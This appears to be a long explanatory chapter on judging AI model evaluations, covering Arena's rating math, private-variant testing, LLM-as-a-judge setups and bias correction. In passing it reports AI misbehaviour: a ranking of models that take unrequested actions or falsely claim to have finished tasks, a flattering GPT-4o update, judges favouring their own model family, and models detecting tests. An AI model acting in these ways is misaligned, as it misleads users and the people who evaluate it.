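A model with a strength of 4 should beat a model with a strength of 3 in 4/7 of their battles, or 57%. Arena displays strengths on the scale used in chess, where a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. If model i leads model j by d points, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is 0.75, so the expected win rate is 1/1.75, again 57%.

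| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena fixed the scale by setting the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

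A program then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A won 60 of 100 battles against B, B won 60 of 100 against C, and A never met C. A 60% win rate is odds of 1.5 to 1, or a lead of 70.4 points. The two leads add up, so A is about 141 points ahead of C and should win 69% of their battles.

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. If A wins 50 battles against B, ties 30 and loses 20, it gets 65% of the credit and a lead of 108 points. Arena's developers have also suggested leaving out ties, which would give A 50 wins out of 70 and a lead of 159 points.

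The site originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. The ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, and recent games count most. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but not a model that stays the same. In December 2023, with about 130,000 votes for more than 40 models, the research group behind the site switched to Bradley-Terry. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that this made the ratings much more stable.

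### The margin of error

The margin of error in a model's score depends mainly on the number of votes. Near a win rate of 50%, one point of score corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate. The standard error of a win rate over n votes is at most 0.5/√n, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n points if the opponents are evenly matched and their scores are well known. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 22 points for a model with 1,000 votes and about 7 points for one with 10,000. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed.

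Models ranked near each other often have similar scores. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its ranking software, includes a sample ranking in which OpenAI's o3 has 1,079 points and xAI's Grok 3, four places lower, has 1,071. The margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so the sample doesn't show that o3 is better. Even if the 8-point gap were exact, o3 would win only 51% of their battles. Arena now gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst places consistent with the confidence intervals, and buyers should read that before the rank.

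These margins cover only chance, and only if Bradley-Terry's assumptions hold. It gives each model a single strength that applies against every opponent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, its best fit gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. It also assumes that conditions stay the same and that the battles are a fair sample of each model's performance. The battles must also connect all the models, directly or through shared opponents. Two groups with no battles between them have no common scale, and if one group won every battle against the other, the estimated gap between them would be infinite.

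### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters, like the shop's reviewers, may favor length and layout for their own sake. LMSYS (2024) therefore added four features of each reply to the calculation: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The program estimates the models' scores and, at the same time, how much a difference in each feature changes the odds of winning.

Suppose A leads B by 50 points and writes longer replies. If the program finds that this difference in length usually adds 30 points, A's adjusted lead is 20 points. Its expected win rate against B is then 53% for replies of equal length, down from 57% before the adjustment. In the original analysis, length mattered far more than the other features. The adjustment lowered the rank of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had placed surprisingly high, and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

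The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because if models that know more also write longer replies, the adjustment removes some of the credit for knowledge. Arena acknowledges the same problem with a later adjustment for positive tone, since tone and quality may be correlated for reasons that cannot be determined from the data. The adjustment also covers only the features that the program counts. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can exploit a preference for links and emojis, as well as lists and bold text, to climb rankings such as Arena's. A model that drops sharply after the adjustment probably owes part of its original rank to presentation, but the size of the drop only roughly indicates how much.

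### Unequal access to tests and data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of favoring a few large developers. Their study drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models. The study began because Cohere suspected that Arena was showing its model too rarely. The paper discloses Cohere's role, and most of the battle data are public, so the conflict of interest is a better reason to check the interpretation than to doubt the counts.

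Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and used the models' replies about their own identity to trace the code-named ones to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. They found none from academic labs.

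Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the charge that Arena favored companies for being big. But in the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had left this unclear and that a smaller lab could easily have missed the opportunity.

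Developers also get unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from battles and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, models with public weights 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that open models received 40.9%, not 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

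Some of the difference comes from how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. A developer that runs its own model for Arena also sees every prompt the model receives, while one whose model runs on another company's servers may have to request a 20% share of those prompts.

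These prompts are useful for training because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage of training on them, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

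| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell slightly. This is good evidence that such data can improve a model's performance on Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable. If human voters had reacted the same way, the gain would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale. But as Arena pointed out, a language model judged the answers instead of people, on a fixed set of prompts. Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own, but the agreement may be weaker for models trained on Arena data, since the training may have taught them to give answers that the judge rates highly. The researchers also had far less data than a large developer could collect, so the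 true effect on human votes could be larger or smaller.

Retired models cause a different problem, because they keep scores based on an old mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task, B beat D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. When the second kind became more common after D had retired, B and C ranked too high and A and D too low. The models' strengths were invented, so the simulation shows how the error can arise but not how large it is on Arena.

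### Picking the best of several variants

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest score benefits from luck. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants and measures each with a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant. If the errors are normally distributed, each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 15 points above its true level. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The highest score is therefore too high by a median of 15 points and a mean of 15.4.

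| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

An excess of 15 points adds only about two percentage points to a model's expected win rate, but it can move the model above several close rivals.

Real variants are not equally good, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measurement has a standard error of σ, the two parts for ten variants are, on average,

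real gain = 1.54 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck = 1.54 × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With τ = 20 and σ = 10, the winner appears to lead the average variant by 34.4 points, of which 27.5 reflect voters' real preference for that variant and 6.9 are luck. Even the real part of the lead gives the developer an advantage over a rival that enters only one model and may not have chosen the one that Arena's voters would like best.

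This distinction helps clarify the dispute over how much private testing raises scores. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena is right, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 points for luck alone with that many votes, or 12 if three votes in ten are ties. Arena's figure is therefore plausible for luck, but it leaves out any real gain from choosing among different variants.

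Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains an advantage. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. That gap slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so at least some of it is probably real.

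New votes gradually shrink the part of a score that came from luck. If the best of ten variants starts 15.4 points too high after 1,200 votes and then collects 2,000 more, its average over all 3,200 votes is only 5.8 points too high. A score based on the new votes alone would not be too high at all.

### The two versions of Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, one of the models in the series. That score put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The experimental version's replies were long, chatty and full of emojis, while the downloadable version's were plainer. The downloadable version ranked only about 32nd when Arena tested it.

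Meta had called the ranked version experimental in its announcement, but many readers thought the score belonged to the released model. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, picking the highest-scoring of 27 variants would add only about 20 points by luck. The difference between the ranked and released models probably explains most of the fall.

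A buyer can guard against this by checking that the name in the ranking exactly matches the name of the model on sale. For example, LMArena's sample ranking lists the Meta model as "llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental".

### The rules Arena changed

In its reply to the paper, Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional. Under LMArena's 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score was provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. By the April 30, 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rule covered every model that had been tested anonymously, but required only "enough fresh votes" instead of a specific number.

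A developer whose model enters the ranking before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. These rules address what went wrong with Llama 4, though Arena does not explain in its policy how it would detect a small change in a hosted model. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's message, but the current version no longer mentions this option.

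Arena adopted only some of what Singh and colleagues had asked for.

| Issue | What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of private variants | Publish all of them permanently | Share them privately with the developer |
| Number of private variants | A public limit, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, if Arena has room |
| Retired models | A full list, and equal treatment of open and proprietary models | A full list |
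| Choice of models for battles | Priority for pairs with the most uncertain results | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |

A developer can still test many variants, withdraw the weak ones and release the one that voters like best. Fresh votes correct for luck in that model's score, but the developer keeps the advantage of having had more variants to choose from. Arena also still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. It defends private testing as a way to find a developer's best model, which is reasonable if the purpose is to make models that people like. Publishing every score would be better for comparing developers fairly, because readers could see how many variants each developer tested before choosing one.

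### What happens when a few votes disappear

In a study of a different weakness, Huang and colleagues found that dropping 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model ranked first. Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, so their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models. It removes the most influential votes, then recalculates all the scores to check whether the order has changed.

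The researchers got this result by searching for the most damaging votes to remove. Deleting the same number at random would rarely matter. A model with 2,000 votes against equal opponents loses about 0.17 points if one of its wins is deleted, or up to about twice that if the win was a surprise. A handful of deletions can therefore reverse only a very small lead, far inside the model's 15-point margin of error. First place can depend on a few votes when two models are nearly tied, but the result is not evidence that anyone tampered with the votes or that a model far down the ranking might really be the best.

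Rankings based on MT-bench, a smaller collection of comparisons, were more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is because experts judged answers to carefully written prompts, but larger gaps between the models would have the same effect. They found no consistent difference between votes by people and by language models.

Manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred added votes changed the top of the ranking. They also cite work showing that attackers can recognize models by their replies and vote for the one they want to promote.

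### Arena as a business

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualized revenue more than tripled from $30 million over the same period. This growth came from paid evaluations, which give customers detailed analyses based on visitors' feedback. The Next Web notes that customers pay according to use, so the revenue may not recur.

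The investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Both have invested in companies that Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI. This adds to the conflict of interest Arena has from its paying customers. Outsiders can use the public part of the data to check the calculation, but not to check how Arena selected the battles it keeps private.

Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Arena had collected more than 10 million votes, while Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, has put the total at more than 82 million. The larger number may include kinds of feedback that the smaller one leaves out.

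With the October funding, Arena introduced a ranking of how far models depart from what users want. It is based on whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary results, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Visitors may not notice these failures when choosing the more appealing reply, so by adding the ranking Arena partly concedes that preference votes are not enough.

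### Votes as a measure of quality

The best argument for votes is that they cover work for which nobody can write an answer key. Visitors ask their own questions and judge the replies by their own needs. Because new questions arrive every day, a developer cannot prepare a model for all of them in advance, as it could with a fixed benchmark. Arena adds that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can detect that they are being tested. Votes also show directly what people like, which matters to a company that wants customers to keep using its chatbot.

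But visitors choose their own prompts, and their interests may differ greatly from a buyer's. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, which would exclude many contracts and reports. A vote records only a preference. Few visitors will check a citation or run a calculation, and users in OpenAI's test liked the flattering GPT-4o update.

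An overall average can hide the result a buyer needs. Suppose 80% of prompts are casual conversation, where Model A beats Model B 62% of the time, and 20% are programming tasks, where A wins only 37%. Overall, A wins 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 37% = 57% of battles and leads by 50 points. A software company that picked A because of this lead would get the model that loses nearly two-thirds of the programming battles. Arena publishes separate rankings for uses such as web development, search and documents. These are a better starting point than the overall table, although each has a wider margin of error because it uses fewer votes. The shop can use them to choose a few candidates, then test those on its own customers' emails.

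## Using a model in place of the human reviewer

The online shop wants to know whether a model's emails are correct and clear, and to check again whenever it changes the model's instructions. Word-overlap metrics can't measure correctness or clarity, and human review is too slow to repeat after every change, so cloud platforms offer model judges as a third option. AWS announced a preview for Bedrock in *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation now includes LLM-as-a-judge (Preview)* (2024). Three months later, it promised "human-like evaluation quality at lower cost" in *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation LLM-as-a-judge is now generally available* (2025). The cost is probably lower, but the quality varies greatly from task to task.

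### A judge job on Amazon Bedrock

In AWS's *Create a model evaluation job using built-in metrics*, the customer picks a judge model, a model to test, one or more criteria and a file of prompts. Bedrock sends the prompts to the model under test. For each criterion, it then inserts the prompt and the reply into a template and sends that to the judge. The customer can also upload replies from a model outside Bedrock. If the tested model runs on Bedrock, both models must be available in the same AWS region, according to AWS's *Create a model evaluation job that uses an LLM as a judge*.

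The judge gives its reasons and picks a label from a fixed scale, and Bedrock converts the label to a number. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* explains that the console shows a histogram of the scores and the judge's reasons for the first five prompts. The first five are a poor sample, so the customer should also read some of the other explanations in the full report.

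AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists 11 built-in criteria. Bedrock uses the scales below when Claude Opus 4.5 is the judge.

| Criterion | What the judge checks | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the reply is right | 3 points |
| Completeness | Whether it answers every part of the prompt | 5 points |
| Faithfulness | Whether it adds information not found in the prompt | 5 points |
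| Helpfulness | Whether it is useful, sensible and anticipates needs | 7 points |
| Logical coherence | Gaps and contradictions in the reasoning | 5 points |
| Relevance | Whether it keeps to the question | 5 points |
| Following instructions | Whether it respects the exact directions | Yes, no or not applicable |
| Professional style and tone | Whether it suits a professional setting | 5 points |
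| Harmfulness | Harmful content | Yes or no |
| Stereotyping | Stereotypes, positive or negative | Yes or no |
| Refusal | Whether it declines to answer | Yes or no |

Customers can also write their own criteria. AWS publishes the templates for each judge, and these are worth reading before using the built-in criteria. The set in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* includes a twelfth criterion, readability. Under these templates, an evasive reply counts as faithful by default, passes for following instructions and "most likely has excellent readability", so a model that evaded every question could score well on all three criteria.

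The correctness template has two versions, one for use with a reference answer and one for use without. In the first, a reply that matches the shop's reference answer counts as correct even if it "is not truthful", so an error in the reference answer can make the score wrong. The second still includes an instruction to compare the reply with a reference answer, although it contains none. The judge then has to rely on its own knowledge, which is unlikely to include the shop's returns policy. The shop should supply reference answers, after checking them for errors.

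AWS allows only the models on its list to act as judges. They come from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and the newest include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The list doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, so the model under test may be stronger than every permitted judge. AWS's sample code uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, so a customer who copies it will get a weak judge.

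### How closely judges match people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test, MT-Bench. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer 85% of the time, while two reviewers agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66% and 63%, respectively.

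Agreement also rose with the difference between the models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A buyer choosing between two good models should expect agreement closer to 70%. On the difficult pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o was right only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Newer model judges agree closely with human reviewers on narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 checklist items, though all the replies came from one model. Judges can also match experts on broader questions if the experts often disagree with each other. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's, while a smaller Qwen judge reached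 0.43. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts about research reports, while experts agreed with each other on 58%. That test had only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's agreement with experts runs from 54% to 80%.

Medicine has the most evidence. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety, where physicians also disagree. The results also depend on how agreement is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with a majority only 51%.

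*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five tasks, using the scoring criteria from the original studies.

| Clinical task | Agreement between physicians | Best judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
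| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency-room cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The table overstates how well judges would perform in practice because it shows the best judge for each task, whereas a buyer has to choose one before seeing the results. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 matched the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time.

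Model judges can match human reviewers much less closely on expert work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written papers for a Polish legal exam and was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It scored every paper higher than the examining committee did, overlooked many legal weaknesses and barely distinguished the good papers from the bad ones. Newer judges can also be lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted part of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether models detected the gap. On a sample of 50 replies, four model judges approved between 66% and 84%. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so the judges were clearly lenient only by the stricter clinician's standard.

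Model judges may also rely too much on the reference answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) measured agreement between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts and those of experts at a kappa of 0.649. Where they disagreed, the experts had mostly looked for clinically relevant errors, while the judge gave more weight to wording that resembled the reference.

### Matching a biased majority

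A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still make many mistakes. In the earlier example, nine out of ten reviewers are wrong on a quarter of the pairs, and nine out of ten are right on the rest. Two reviewers agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a single reviewer on 90%. The judge seems to outperform the reviewers, but it is wrong on the quarter of pairs where most of them are wrong.

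*What Users Cannot See* (2026) also warns about averages. Averaging two experts' ratings removes some of each expert's quirks, so a judge may match the average more closely than the experts match each other, even if it rates no better than they do. Averaging doesn't remove biases that reviewers share, so if they all favor long replies, a judge that matches their average will too. Similarly, a judge that perfectly predicted users' votes would have approved the flattering GPT-4o update. Developers also train models on human preferences, so a judge may have learned such biases before anyone compares it with reviewers.

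### Testing a judge for errors

To test whether order affects the verdict, the shop can show the judge every pair twice, with the replies swapped. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers from the same model. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude v1 in only 24%. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts. A judge choosing at random would reverse half, so position must have influenced some of the verdicts. These were older models, and the shop's judge may do much better. Counting a win only if the judge picks the same reply both times removes the advantage of position, but it turns many real preferences into ties. Bedrock's built-in criteria avoid the problem because the judge sees one reply at a time.

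Model judges can be tested for length bias in the same way as people, by having them compare a reply with a padded copy of it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its list. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. With so few answers, GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

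Small changes to the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten math questions in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out separately. But more guidance doesn't always help. When Buckley and colleagues gave a Qwen judge five examples of physicians' scores, its agreement with physicians on one task fell from 76% to 67%. Training the same model on a few scored cases raised agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 points, but Bedrock's list of judges doesn't include models the customer has trained. The shop should score the same human-labeled replies with two or three wordings of its criterion, keep the wording that best matches the human labels, and then check it on labeled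 replies that weren't used to choose it.

A new judge can change the scores even if the tested model stays the same. When Buckley and colleagues had three commercial judges score the same answers to the landmark cases, the average scores were 74%, 59% and 57%. A company that switched from the first judge to the third would see a 17-point drop. Some of Bedrock's judges have a date in their identifiers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 do not, so their names may not reveal an update. When the judge changes, the customer can run the new one on the replies that people have already labeled and estimate its error rates again. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this requires no new human work.

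### When a candidate's vendor supplies the judge

If an Anthropic model acting as judge ranks a Claude model first, the Claude model may be the best or the judge may favor it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing how different judges rated the same model family. The judges scored answers from related models, but not their own.

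| Family | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3.4 |

The Qwen judge's results alone would have been misleading. It gave Qwen a win rate 16 points higher than the average it gave the other families, but about half of that gap came from Qwen's better answers. The Yi judge seemed unbiased because it favored a weak family just enough to bring it level with the others.

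If a judge model favors its own family by 7 points, a model from that family would win 57% of comparisons against an equally good rival. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is only about 3 points, so the advantage would look real, and an advantage of that size can decide a purchase. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

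Studies disagree on whether current commercial models favor their own or their vendor's answers when they act as judges, so a buyer can't assume that a given judge is biased or that it is fair. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and removing the detailed scoring criteria did not weaken the effect. Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5's replies gained about 10 points from their own vendor's judge, enough to change which model looked safest. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference, and *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong one in a test of child safety.

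The shop should therefore avoid relying on a single judge from the same vendor as a candidate. On Bedrock, AWS selects the permitted judges, writes their templates and offers its own Nova models as both judges and candidates. To compare a Claude model with a GPT model, the shop could use an Amazon, Meta or Mistral judge, though the listed Meta and Mistral models date from 2024. It could also have one Anthropic judge and one OpenAI judge score both candidates. If each judge favors its own vendor's model by the same amount, the biases cancel out in the average. Dropping each candidate's own judge from a larger panel is less safe, because different judges then score each candidate, and some are stricter than others.

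### Correcting the score with human labels

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones, and reports that 60% of a model's replies pass. Let g be the true share of good replies. The reported rate combines the two kinds of pass:

0.60 = 0.90 × g + 0.30 × (1 − g)

The solution is g = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, so only half of the replies are good. Out of every 100 replies, the judge passes 45 good ones and 15 bad ones.

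Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend adjusting the reported share of good replies for the judge's error rates, using a correction from medical screening that dates from 1978. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. The share it reports is too high if fewer than 75% of replies are good and too low if more are. A model with 90% good replies would get only 84%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 6.

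The customer can estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of replies as good or bad and comparing their labels with the judge's. This is needed even when agreement is high. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, but it passed 62.1% of all the answers, while people passed 72.0%. It passed 85% of the answers people accepted and 3% of those they rejected. If its pass rate were later 70% and its error rates were the same, the corrected pass rate would be 82%.

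The correction has a margin of error because the error rates come from a sample. If the shop labels 100 good and 100 bad replies for the first judge, the estimate of 50% has a margin of about 9 points, however many other replies the judge scores. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the number of labels needed for a margin of 5 points. The table assumes that half of all replies and half of the labeled replies are good, and that the judge scores a very large number of replies.

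| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| People alone, on a random sample | 384 |
| Judge that passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones | 640 |
| Judge that passes 85% of good replies and 3% of bad ones | 180 |
| Judge that passes 95% of good replies and 5% of bad ones | 90 |

With the first judge, the shop would do better to use the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies reduces the labeling only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. That threshold rises to 93% if nine replies in ten are good, so evaluating a strong model requires a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to reduce the labeling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

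### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the difference between the judge's pass rates for good and bad replies, which is 0.60 in the example. When that difference is close to zero, a small error in either rate produces a large error in the result. In the example, a reported pass rate below 30% would produce a negative share of good replies. A result well below zero suggests that the error rates don't apply to the replies being scored.

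The correction can also make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose half of each model's replies are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good replies from either model. It passes 30% of Model A's bad replies but 40% of Model B's, because B's sound more confident. The judge therefore passes 60% of A's replies and 65% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% and 58%, so B's false lead grows from 5 points to 8.

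Fiedler found a more extreme case in biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but scores from the judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. A different method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

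The shop should therefore label replies from both candidates, which doubles the work, and compare the judge's error rates before using the formula. The reviewers should label the replies before seeing the judge's verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed reviewers GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the reviewers were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. The formula assumes the human labels are correct, so it can't remove an error that the reviewers and the judge share. If the judge barely separates good replies from bad ones, or its error rates clearly differ between the candidates, the shop should base its choice on the human labels alone.

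## Judging the results a vendor publishes

To choose two models to test on its own emails, the online shop probably started with the tables that developers publish at launch. The shop can't repeat most of the tests behind them, but it can find out what each figure refers to and how far to trust it, often from the footnotes alone.

### Eight checks for a launch table

The order matters, because a small margin of error is worthless if the score belongs to a different model from the one on sale.

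| Check | What to find out |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact version | Whether the tested model and its effort setting match what customers can buy |
| 2. Test setup | Which prompts, tools and surrounding software the tester used, and whether every model in the row had the same ones |
| 3. Attempts and budget | How many tries the model had at each task, how the tester chose among them, and how much computing it could use |
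| 4. Rivals' scores | Who ran the competing models, and at what settings |
| 5. Missing tests | Which rows have no rival scores, and which results the developer leaves out of its summary |
| 6. Margin of error | How many tasks the test has, and whether the gap is larger than chance would produce |
| 7. Leakage | Whether the developer looked for the test in its training data and for copied answers in the logs |
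| 8. Raw outputs | Whether outsiders can read the model's answers or at least run the test again |

### The checks applied to GPT-5.5

The full tables in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 23, 2026) have 37 rows of scores comparing GPT-5.5 with its predecessor GPT-5.4, the more expensive Pro versions of both, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

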